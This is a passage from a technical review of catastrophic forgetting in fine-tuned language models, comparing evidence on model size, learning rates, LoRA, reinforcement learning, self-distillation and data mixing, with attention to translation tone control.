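Other comparisons found no clear effect of model size. *CapTrack* (2026), which tests many abilities before and after fine-tuning, reports no consistent relation between model size and loss for most of them, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models of all sizes gave up old abilities as they gained new ones. They also cite Luo and colleagues as evidence that larger models forget less, but that study found the opposite.

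A larger model therefore doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, although Joshi and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 14B new tasks with little or no forgetting by using suitable training settings. The amount of data is also a poor guide to how much a model forgets when the settings differ. The 7B model in the table lost 17 points after 1,000 examples per task, while the Llama model that Scholz and colleagues trained on a million Spanish-English examples lost 11, though the two studies used different benchmarks.

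### From loss on text to the loss of an ability

Kalajdzievski and Bethune et al. fitted their formulas to predictions on general text. Neither study fitted a formula to formality control or to learning from examples in the prompt, and the general-text formulas can't be used in place of one.

In Kalajdzievski's tests, the same type of formula fit forgetting on both the news and OpenOrca datasets, but the two datasets weakened specific abilities to different degrees. Training on news lowered accuracy on ARC's science questions much more than training on OpenOrca did, while training on OpenOrca weakened refusals of harmful requests more.

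A rough calculation with the Europarl formula supports this. Stap and colleagues first tested LLaMA-7B after 18,000 pairs, or about 900,000 tokens at 50 tokens per pair. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts that this much data raises the loss by about 0.009, not counting the constant E. By then, LLaMA-7B had lost 12 points of accuracy on informal requests. The formula comes from much smaller models and from running text, so its prediction may well be wrong for LLaMA-7B. But even an accurate prediction of the average loss would reveal little about tone, because so few words depend on it. If one token in 1,000 depends on tone and the loss on each of these tokens rises by 3, the average loss rises by only 0.003, even though the probability of each correct token falls to about a twentieth of what it was.

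A smooth rise in loss can also cause a sudden failure. Suppose a model asked for an informal German translation gives *du* a probability of 0.9 and *Sie* 0.1. If the loss on *du* rises by 0.5, its probability falls to 0.55, and a model that always picks the most likely word still writes *du*. If the loss rises by 0.7, the probability falls to 0.45 and the model writes *Sie*. How accuracy declines over a whole test set therefore depends on how confident the model was about each sentence before fine-tuning.

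A formula for accuracy on formality would also need a lower limit, because loss can keep rising indefinitely but accuracy stops falling at about 50%. Much of the drop can come early, so researchers would need separate training runs on a few hundred to a few thousand pairs, as well as larger runs, to find the shape of the curve.

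## Are the lost abilities erased or only no longer used?

Much of what a model seems to lose in fine-tuning is still there. In several experiments, researchers recovered most of the lost answers by adding examples to the prompt or briefly retraining the model. But long training can erase an ability. Small models first stop using the ability and only later lose the internal representations behind it. Nobody has yet followed both stages in a large model.

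### What each account predicts

If an ability is intact but unused, a different prompt or a little retraining should bring it back. If fine-tuning has erased it, no prompt will restore it, and the model will need about as much training to regain it as a model that never had it would need to learn it.

In 2023, Suhas Kotha and colleagues proposed a version of the first account, the task inference hypothesis. It holds that a model infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the task the model was trained on. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original evidence for the hypothesis came from synthetic data and small models.

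Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a formula that separates the guess from the skill:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(task | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, task)

Take a prompt that asks for an informal German translation, and suppose there are only two possible tasks, following the request and translating without regard to tone. The numbers here are invented. Before fine-tuning, the first task has a probability of 0.95 and leads to *du* 98% of the time, while the second leads to *du* 30% of the time. The probability of *du* is then

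0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.95

If fine-tuning lowers the probability of the first task to 0.2 and changes nothing else, the result is

0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.44

But the result is nearly the same if the guess stays at 0.95 and the skill drops from 0.98 to 0.44. Researchers can't tell these two cases apart from an accuracy score, so they have to change the prompt, retrain the model or examine its activations.

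### Asking in a different way

The best evidence from a fairly recent model is in Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions, with answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. The model's score on TriviaQA, a quiz it has to answer from memory, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its score on the non-medical part of MMLU, where it only has to pick an option, rose slightly, from 64.8% to 65.5%.

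These tests cover different facts, so the team also tested the same facts both ways. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% when the model wrote the answer but hardly changed when it chose from a list. The team then took 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had not. In 77.3% of these, the fine-tuned model's answer was too long or in the wrong form for the scoring program, much like the format drift that Ren and colleagues found after mathematics training. With four examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

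Most of the lost answers were therefore still available, but some of the errors reflected real loss. A steady multiple-choice score also does not prove that the facts were stored as firmly as before, because recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it. A fact could weaken considerably before the model picked the wrong option.

Sun and colleagues trained models on several tasks in a row and then tried to recover answers on the earlier ones. Changes to the prompt that carried no information about the task restored about 90% or more of the sampled answers in two 7B models. But they searched for a separate change for each question, sometimes using the correct answer as the target, so the search may have steered the model towards some of the answers.

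Their other test is less open to this objection. They gave the model the beginning of a correct explanation and let it continue. By the team's own check, the first fifth of the explanation contained no useful information about the answer, yet it partly restored the scores of the 7B and 13B models. Full recovery took more text. Llama 2 13B needed the first 30% of the explanation on one task and 40% on another, and that much text may have given away part of the solution.

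Jiang and colleagues changed the model's activations rather than the prompt. They ran the original model on prompts with examples of a task and found the ten attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contributed most to correct answers. They then added up these heads' average outputs to get a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. In one experiment, adding the original model's vector to the fine-tuned model's activations raised its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a text, by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector for the newly trained task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1.

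In the formula, these changes raise the probability of the right task without retraining the skill, so the gains support the task inference hypothesis. The team tried adding the original vector at five layers and reported the best result, so that result probably overstates the recovery somewhat.

### Retraining on part of the old task

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model retains facts after it starts answering questions about them incorrectly. They trained a new model on 100,000 invented biographies, each with six facts about a person, such as a birthday and an employer. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about these people, which it did with nearly 100% accuracy. Finally, they trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people.

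Within 150 steps of this last round, accuracy on the original people fell to about 10%. The questions had the same form in both rounds, so a change of answer format can't explain the drop.

To see whether the facts were still there, the team retrained the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained at any point in the first 150 steps, and to 96% when they retrained at the end of the last round. The retraining couldn't have supplied the missing facts, because it didn't include the test questions. But it used about 300,000 questions, so the experiment is better evidence that the facts survived than that they can be recovered quickly.

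Zheng and colleagues also compared the directions in which the weights moved. The first 150 steps moved them in nearly the same directions as learning to answer questions had, while later steps moved them in very different directions. The researchers conclude that the early steps mostly undid what the model had learned about answering questions but left its knowledge of the facts intact, and they call the resulting drop in performance "spurious forgetting".

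Fast recovery is more convincing evidence that an ability survived when compared with how fast a model that never had the ability learns it, since a capable model may learn a simple task quickly anyway. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models that write children's stories. They trained one model to write stories with plot twists, among other features, and then fine-tuned it to leave twists out. A second model had never seen twists in training. They then trained both models on stories with twists, and the table shows how often each model produced one.

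| Retraining steps | Twists removed by fine-tuning | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models started at the same level, but the one that had once written twists learned to write them much faster. Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around an ability that stays mostly intact. In even smaller models that counted letters, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old behaviour. Higher learning rates changed the underlying ability more.

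A lost ability sometimes returns without further training on it. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (2025), Zhu, Gong and colleagues taught five skills, one after another, to models that answer questions about images. Learning to count objects lowered the models' scores on general tests, but learning the next skill partly restored them. Training on counting had also made number words more likely in picture descriptions, which suggests that a tendency to answer with numbers had hidden the other abilities. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks, accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero and rose again during training on later tasks.

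Longer training can leave much less to recover. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then on another, such as German and then French. After 4,000 steps of French, a model predicted German text hardly better from real recordings than from shuffled input. Models that had lost their first language this way later relearned it only 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it. Replacing the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound, removed much of this advantage. These aren't language models, but they show that an ability can be mostly lost and still make relearning faster.

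### Removing rules from an artificial grammar

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) follows the process from first suppression to erasure. (This is a different team from the Luo and colleagues who trained models on five tasks in a row.) Luo, Lee and colleagues used an artificial grammar so they would know exactly which rules a model had learned.

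In the main experiment, the grammar has 24 symbols and four levels. It starts with one symbol and replaces it with a pair, then replaces each symbol in that pair with another pair, and so on until there are 16 tokens. At each level, a symbol has six possible pairs, which act as synonyms for it. No pair belongs to two symbols, so the 16 tokens determine the symbol at the top. Each sequence takes 15 replacements, so the grammar can produce 24 × 6¹⁵, or about 11 trillion, sequences.

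The team trained a model with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level, and fine-tuned the model on sequences made from the rest. The new data never used the deleted rules, just as a dataset of formal translations never uses *du*, but nothing in it was unfamiliar or contradicted those rules.

Luo and colleagues tracked three things during fine-tuning.

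1. **Generation.** The model wrote sequences, and a program counted how often they used deleted pairs. The share fell quickly from one half to almost zero, starting at the lowest level. Each level above took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it.
2. **Representation.** The team replaced a remaining pair in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's activations for the two versions. They stayed almost identical long after the model had stopped writing deleted pairs. They began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more steps.
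3. **Use in context.** The model had to predict the last token of sequences that contained deleted pairs earlier on, where the right prediction followed the remaining rules. Its loss stayed close to the lowest possible value until the activations began to diverge, and then rose.

So for most of the fine-tuning, the model could read the deleted pairs correctly but almost never wrote them.

The team also gave the model the first half of a sequence, which contained deleted pairs, and let it write the rest. The model still used almost only the remaining pairs, even while its representations of the deleted ones were intact. This affects how to interpret the recovery experiments, because a prompt can fail to revive an ability that has not been erased.

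Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either. In a single run, the team retrained the model on the full grammar from various points in the fine-tuning. Relearning began to take longer before the representations had decayed, because the deleted pairs had become less and less probable, which took more steps to undo. At that stage, the model still relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. Once the representations had decayed, it kept this advantage only at the top level.

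### Why halving the learning rate affects the two stages differently

The team trained the model with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the gradients so that each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step. If the steps all go in the same direction, the parameter has moved a distance of about η × t after *t* steps. If their directions are random, they partly cancel out, and the typical distance is only η × √t. The number of steps needed to move a distance *d* is therefore

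steady direction: t = d ÷ η

random directions: t = (d ÷ η)²

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps before a model stops using an ability and quadruples the number before it loses the representations. The table applies this to an invented model for which these numbers are 1,000 and one million.

| Learning rate | Stops using the ability | Loses the representations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
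| Half | 2,000 steps | 4 million steps |
| One tenth | 10,000 steps | 100 million steps |

Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates η over a tenfold range. The model stopped generating the deleted pairs after a time proportional to 1/η, and the representations decayed after a time proportional to 1/η². This fits their explanation that the training data steadily pushes the model away from writing them, while the representations decay through random differences between batches.

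To test this explanation, they removed the steady push by dropping any wrong token from the loss once its probability fell below about 1/3,000 of the most likely token's. The model's use of deleted pairs then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. In other runs, a pull towards the original parameters delayed or prevented the decay without changing how soon the model stopped writing deleted pairs.

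### A model that stopped writing French

The team then repeated the tests with real text. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone.

The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100. To examine its representations, the team compared its activations for French sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. After about 100 steps, the two sets of activations began to grow alike, which means they reflected less of how the words fit together. From around then, relevant French text helped the model predict the next sentence no more than random French text did.

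After 100 steps of training on English, the model recovered its French almost immediately when retrained on French. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model trained only on English. Results for English and Turkish were similar.

The two stages were much closer together here than in the artificial grammar. Each step used 64 sequences of 512 tokens, so 100 steps covered about 3.3 million tokens and 1,000 steps about 33 million, which is 1% of the number used in pretraining. A small model can therefore lose most of a language after a modest amount of fine-tuning.

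The study's largest models were Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Python code rewritten in a single formatting style. The two stages were separate only in some cases.

### What this suggests about the amount of data

If large models behave like these small ones, a short run on a small dataset would mostly suppress abilities, and a very long run on a large dataset would also erase them. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested it by varying the size of the dataset. Suppression would help to explain why losses can appear so early. Stap's LLaMA-7B, for example, was already worse at informal requests after about 140 steps.

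Erasure began after about 100 steps in the bilingual model and far later in the artificial grammar, so we can't use the starting point in one model to predict it in another. We therefore don't know whether the 15,625 steps in the Spanish runs by Scholz and colleagues were enough to erase any of Llama's control over tone. The control examples that protected its formality score may have kept an existing ability in use, or the model may have learned from scratch how to respond to their particular wording.

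Researchers could settle this by fine-tuning a large model on several amounts of parallel data and checking whether each version's activations still distinguish formal from informal requests. That check wouldn't be enough by itself, because He and Hu found that a measure of attention can stay almost the same while a model gets worse at using examples. The researchers would also need to retrain each version on a few hundred requests and compare its progress with that of a similar model that had never learned to control tone.

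## How much depends on the learning rate and the training method?

Forgetting depends heavily on the learning rate. In several experiments, a lower rate prevented most of the forgetting and only slightly reduced performance on the new task. Training a model on its own answers (on-policy training) also reduces forgetting, but part of its reported advantage came from comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning at needlessly high learning rates. It is unclear whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning when both learn the new task equally well. None of the main studies of learning rates or on-policy training tested control over tone, gender or length in translation.

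### Smaller steps to the same result

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned small Qwen and Gemma models on two specialised tasks: working out a clinical score from a patient note (MedCalc) and judging how well a product matches a shopper's search (ESCI). At a learning rate of 0.000001, the models kept far more of their general abilities than at higher rates, and in most cases they did the new task about as well. In some runs at the low rate, they still lost some general ability, and in others they did noticeably worse on the new task than at higher rates.

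The team also derived an upper limit on the damage to general abilities:

general damage ≤ k₁ × Δ + k₂ × Δ² × λ

Here Δ is the improvement on the new task, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so even the lowest learning rate doesn't guarantee zero forgetting.

According to a related result, the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens in each answer to which the model assigns low probability. If a worked solution has 25 times as many such tokens as a bare label, the largest safe step is a fifth as large. This fits the ESCI runs, in which a learning rate of 0.000005 did about as well as 0.000001 when the training answers were only labels, but not when they included reasoning.

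Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that models fine-tuned at higher learning rates lost more general ability than models fine-tuned at lower rates to the same training loss. Low rates therefore don't reduce forgetting only by making models fit the training data less closely. The team fine-tuned four base models of about a billion parameters each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and tested them on six general tasks during training. The models lost some general ability in every run. At any given training loss, higher rates also turned the models' internal activations further away from those of the original. The team deliberately measured fit only by training loss, so the comparison doesn't cover how well the models handled new conversations.

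To find the cause, they examined points on the straight line between the weights before an update and the weights after it. Along the line, the angle between the new and original activations grew steadily, but the loss fell more and more slowly. Suppose a full step lowers the loss by 5 units and turns the activations by 1 degree, while a half step lowers the loss by 3.75 units and turns them by 0.5 degrees. The full step then turns the activations by 0.2 degrees per unit of loss removed, and the half step by only 0.13. A model that reaches the same loss in smaller steps therefore stays closer to the original.

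No single learning rate is safe for every model. Lin and colleagues saw more damage at 0.000005 on data with worked reasoning, but Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a different model on different tasks at 0.00003 with little average loss.

At a low rate, smaller batches can help by giving the model more update steps. A developer who lowers the rate but keeps large batches may conclude that low rates can't teach the task, when the model has had too few updates. Extra epochs helped less in Joshi and colleagues' one test of them, where a third epoch at a low rate added a little to the gain on science questions but didn't match two epochs at a higher rate. Stopping sooner wouldn't have prevented the worst losses of other abilities, because they began early in training.

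### When longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage

Some models lose more in fine-tuning the longer they were pretrained. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where this extra damage outweighs the benefit of longer pretraining. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH, each with the learning rate that worked best for the new task.

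Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on the science questions in ARC. The 3-trillion-token version did roughly as well as one pretrained on only 1.5 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens.

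Springer and colleagues then pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models pretrained for longer got worse by more. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. At a high enough rate, further pretraining eventually increased the damage faster than it improved the base model.

Rofin and colleagues link this fragility to sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around the current weights. For a single parameter with curvature *h* and a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent gives

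new distance from the minimum = (1 − η × h) × old distance

If the learning rate η times the sharpness h is greater than 2, each step overshoots and leaves the parameter further from the minimum than before. Training can therefore settle only where the sharpness is below about 2/η. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in sharper regions, where fine-tuning disturbs it more. Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved that language models follow this rule, since they train with other optimisers and on random batches.

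Their main evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Its estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate in pretraining, rather than the number of tokens alone, causes the harm from overtraining. But the small models from Springer and colleagues all finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero, and the ones trained longer were still more fragile. Longer runs also include more steps at low rates, so those experiments don't separate the effect of the falling rate from that of the number of tokens. Someone fine-tuning a released model usually can't change its pretraining, but can choose the lowest learning rate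 at which the model still learns the task.

### Does LoRA forget less at the same gain?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA learns less of the new task than full fine-tuning but also forgets less of what the model could already do. This doesn't settle whether LoRA has a real advantage, because full fine-tuning also forgets less when it learns less, for instance after a shorter run.

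Later evidence is mixed. In Kalajdzievski's runs, forgetting depended mainly on how far the fine-tuning loss had fallen and hardly at all on the number of trained parameters. Liu and Niehues saw no clear advantage for LoRA in translation. In the Spanish runs by Scholz and colleagues, however, models trained with LoRA translated about as well as those trained with standard fine-tuning and lost only half as much on general benchmarks.

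Lin and colleagues tested LoRA on MedCalc with three models, using the learning rate that had worked well for ordinary SFT, 0.000001. LoRA averaged 18.1% on the task, compared with 53.4% for ordinary SFT. Its average on general tasks was also lower (49.0% against 69.2%), mostly because one model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 12.4%. The comparison is not fair, because LoRA's added matrices barely change the model at such a low rate. That explains the poor result on MedCalc but not Gemma's low general score, since a model that has hardly changed should not have forgotten much.

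A fair test would compare how much each method forgets at the same gain on the fine-tuning task, with each method using its own best learning rate. Joshi and colleagues tuned the learning rate this way for full fine-tuning, but they leave LoRA as an open question.

### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) is on-policy, meaning that it trains a model on the model's own answers, and it makes answers that earn a reward more probable. GRPO, a common version, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

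In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, where the model has to call the right piece of software. They ran dozens of combinations of settings and compared the best results from RL and SFT. With RL, the model improved on the new task while its scores on older benchmarks hardly changed, whereas with SFT each gain came with a loss of older abilities.

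Their explanation is that a task usually has many right answers, and RL favours those the model already gives a high probability. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.3, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6 in total. If training only removes the wrong answers, the correct ones rise in proportion to 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is then log(1 ÷ 0.4), or 0.92, which is the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. If an SFT dataset always contains the second correct answer, the model has to give that answer a probability of 1, and the divergence is log(1 ÷ 0.1), or 2.3.

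Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own outputs and penalises wrong answers, so the team tested these two features separately on the chemistry questions. A method that trained on the model's own correct answers and ignored the wrong ones behaved like GRPO. Another that used fixed answers from other models, both right and wrong, behaved like SFT. The difference therefore came from using the model's own outputs, not from penalising mistakes.

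But training on fixed answers doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. For the small image network trained to tell odd digits from even ones, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the model least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU questions, SFT on answers from a larger Llama model raised the MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. On Countdown, a number puzzle, SFT raised the score by 25.5 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4, while GRPO raised the score by 60.4, again without lowering the average.

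Fully on-policy training is slow because the model has to generate new answers at every step. Chen and colleagues found that SFT also greatly reduced forgetting when the answers were regenerated at the start of each epoch, but not when the original model generated them only once. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, compared with 28.9 points after training on answers from the larger model.

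The learning rate of 0.0001 probably contributed to that result, which is hard to explain by unfamiliar training data alone because the model had written the answers itself. With a learning rate a tenth as high, Chen and colleagues saw less forgetting, but the models also learned less, even after ten epochs.

The KL divergence didn't fully explain the results either. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 across all the runs, and models that moved further from the original sometimes forgot less.

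Chen and colleagues also built a simplified model of the process, using a probability curve with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. An SFT-like objective reached the new peak but reduced the overlap with the old one by 0.12, whereas an RL-like objective left the old peak almost intact. But the SFT-like objective needed a learning rate of 0.15 to reach the new peak, 15 times the rate used for the RL-like objective, and didn't reach it within the run at the lower rate. The simulation therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate.

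### Self-distillation

RL needs a reward, but many datasets contain only example answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method that turns such examples into on-policy training. It uses the same model in two roles.

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question together with the example answer from the dataset. At each token of the student's answer, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
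3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For a student answer with tokens ŷ₁, ŷ₂ and so on, the loss is

L = sum over positions t of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities), given ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁

The teacher's weights move slowly toward the student's. After each step, the teacher's new weights are (1 − α) × teacher + α × student. Joshi and colleagues used an α of 0.01 or 0.05 in their runs.

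The method relies on in-context learning to give the student a teacher that is accurate and close to the original model. On the tool-use data, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with the example answer in its prompt. Its predictions with the example were also closer to the original model's than those of a model trained with SFT, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

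In the team's main test, a model trained with SDFT learned three tasks in a row and kept the earlier ones, while a model trained with SFT lost each task as it learned the next. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose in-context learning was too weak, but scored four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. The team estimates that SDFT takes about four times as long to train as SFT, although Joshi and colleagues put the figure at only 1.9 times.

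SDFT does not guarantee that a model will keep its other abilities. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, describes it as the choice that gives the most weight to new learning, because the teacher's predictions are the complete target. The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text", and use them when it has been given no text.

### Choosing settings for gain and retention

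Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose the settings for each method using only its score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues argue that this makes SFT look much worse than it is, because models trained with different settings can learn a task about equally well but differ widely in what they forget.

They show this with Qwen2.5 7B on the tool-use data. At a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64, SFT scored 67.35% on tool use, but its average on six benchmarks of older abilities fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. At 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, it scored 66.32% on tool use and 63.54% on the benchmarks. The second setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, which is one problem out of 97, and about 9.3 points higher on the benchmarks.

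Joshi and colleagues propose choosing the settings with the highest value of

utility = gain on the new task + change in the average of older abilities

The team calculated this on validation questions and reported results on separate test questions, except for tool use, where the test was too small to split. They also tried choosing the largest gain that kept the loss within a fixed limit, such as 2 or 3 points.

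They also reran four of the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task, followed by the change in older abilities.

| New task and model | SFT, high rate | SFT, lower rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
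| IFEval, Llama 3.2 1B | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Even without RL, most of the forgetting disappears at the lower learning rate with smaller batches. GRPO still does better in three of the four rows, with a larger gain, a smaller loss or both. There is some doubt about which rate Chen and colleagues originally used for the 8B model. Their paper gives 0.000005, but their released training script uses 0.00005. Joshi and colleagues followed the script, and the models in their reruns at that rate lost about as much as the original paper reports for MMLU.

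The next table compares SFT and SDFT on Qwen2.5 7B, each at the settings that gave it the highest utility. The law questions come from the US bar exam. The average loss covers nine kinds of older ability, including IFEval.

| New task | Method | Gain | Average loss | Change on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | −9.0 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | −15.6 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | −7.4 |
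| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | −12.7 |
| Law | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | −22.9 |
| Law | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | −23.3 |

SFT nearly matches SDFT on chemistry and tool use, but on law SDFT gains more and causes about half as much forgetting. With the average loss limited to 3 points, SDFT gains 18.5 points on law and SFT gains 7.3. SDFT also works over a wider range of learning rates, although it can still cause severe forgetting at high rates.

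The last column shows a weakness of the utility rule. The rule gives the average of nine abilities the same weight as the new task, so a nine-point loss in one ability lowers that average by only one point. After the chemistry training, SFT's better coding scores partly offset its nine-point drop in following instructions. On IFEval, SDFT lost more than SFT in all three rows, although the difference was very small on law. Someone who needs a model to follow instructions might prefer the lower learning rate from the first tool-use comparison, where SFT lost only 3.4 points on IFEval.

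A full search covered 21 combinations of settings per task. Joshi and colleagues found that three benchmarks (MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusals) led to the same choice of settings as all nine. A step-by-step search needed four runs per task and chose equally good settings on two of the three tasks. The researchers found no warning sign in the training loss or in how far the weights had moved, so a developer still has to test some of the model's older abilities.

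### Generated answers suffer most

Joshi and colleagues also grouped tests of the older abilities by the form of the answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests in which the model writes its own answer, such as coding, mathematics and IFEval, fell by roughly 20 to 49 points on average. Scores on tests with fixed options, such as MMLU, fell by only 3 to 8 points. In the high-rate tool-use run, IFEval dropped from 73.3 to 40.1 and MMLU from 71.8 to 70.5.

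This resembles the earlier finding that a model trained on medical questions could still pick the right option but often failed to write it. A single bad token can ruin a long answer, whereas in a multiple-choice test the model only has to rank the right option above the others. But the two groups of tests also measure different abilities. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both forms to find out whether the model has lost knowledge or only has trouble expressing it.

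### How much of each argument holds up

Joshi and colleagues show that SFT on fixed answers can teach a new task with little average forgetting, so this doesn't require on-policy training. The largest gaps between the methods, where SFT loses more than 30 points and RL almost none, are mainly due to the training settings. On-policy methods have a smaller advantage than those gaps suggest. They tolerate a wider range of settings, and they do better when a task, such as law, is hard to learn without changing the model a lot.

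*RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss because Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size for SFT and compared the best trade-offs. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun that study. The two teams disagree most directly on the chemistry questions. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters had to give up substantial older abilities to reach high accuracy with SFT. Joshi and colleagues gained 34.6 points with the 7B model and lost an average of 1.4 on older abilities. The teams tested different sets of older abilities and may have trained on different answers. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting that the SDFT paper reports for SFT, and they don't know why.

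### Translation and larger datasets

These results may not carry over to translation controls. In the Spanish runs, Elastic Weight Consolidation preserved general abilities but not control over tone and gender, and a low learning rate could have the same effect. Selective Projection Decay, which pulls layers back towards their original weights, kept about half of that control, so limiting how far the weights move may help somewhat. On-policy training gives the student no practice in following requests for a particular tone if the training prompts include none, even though the student writes its own translations.

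The studies also tested each dataset at only one size, and the datasets were small. Joshi and colleagues used between 1,501 and 4,046 examples per task. Two epochs on the largest set take about 500 steps at a batch size of 16, while the Spanish runs took 15,625 steps.

In the artificial grammar study, a model trained at a tenth of the learning rate took ten times as many steps to stop using an ability. LLaMA-7B had become worse at informal requests by about step 140. If the same held for it, cutting the learning rate to a tenth would only have delayed that loss to about step 1,400, which is still early in a run on a million examples. To check this, researchers could train on 10,000, 100,000 and a million sentence pairs at several learning rates, and compare how well models with the same COMET score control tone.

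## Which training data keeps the abilities while the task improves?

Fine-tuning on translations does less damage when the training data also includes other text. Researchers greatly reduced forgetting by adding ordinary documents, explanations the model wrote itself, or passages from the web, usually with little or no loss on the new task. Some models retained control over tone well, while others retained it poorly. Several developers of recent translation models also train on requests about tone, terminology and format.

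### Ordinary documents beside the translations

Stap and colleagues wanted a remedy that didn't require examples of every ability. They reasoned that the abilities came from pretraining on monolingual text, so more text of that kind might preserve them. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 89,000 sentence pairs from the web and 89,000 paragraphs of news commentary. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the 89,000 pairs alone and, separately, on 178,000 pairs.

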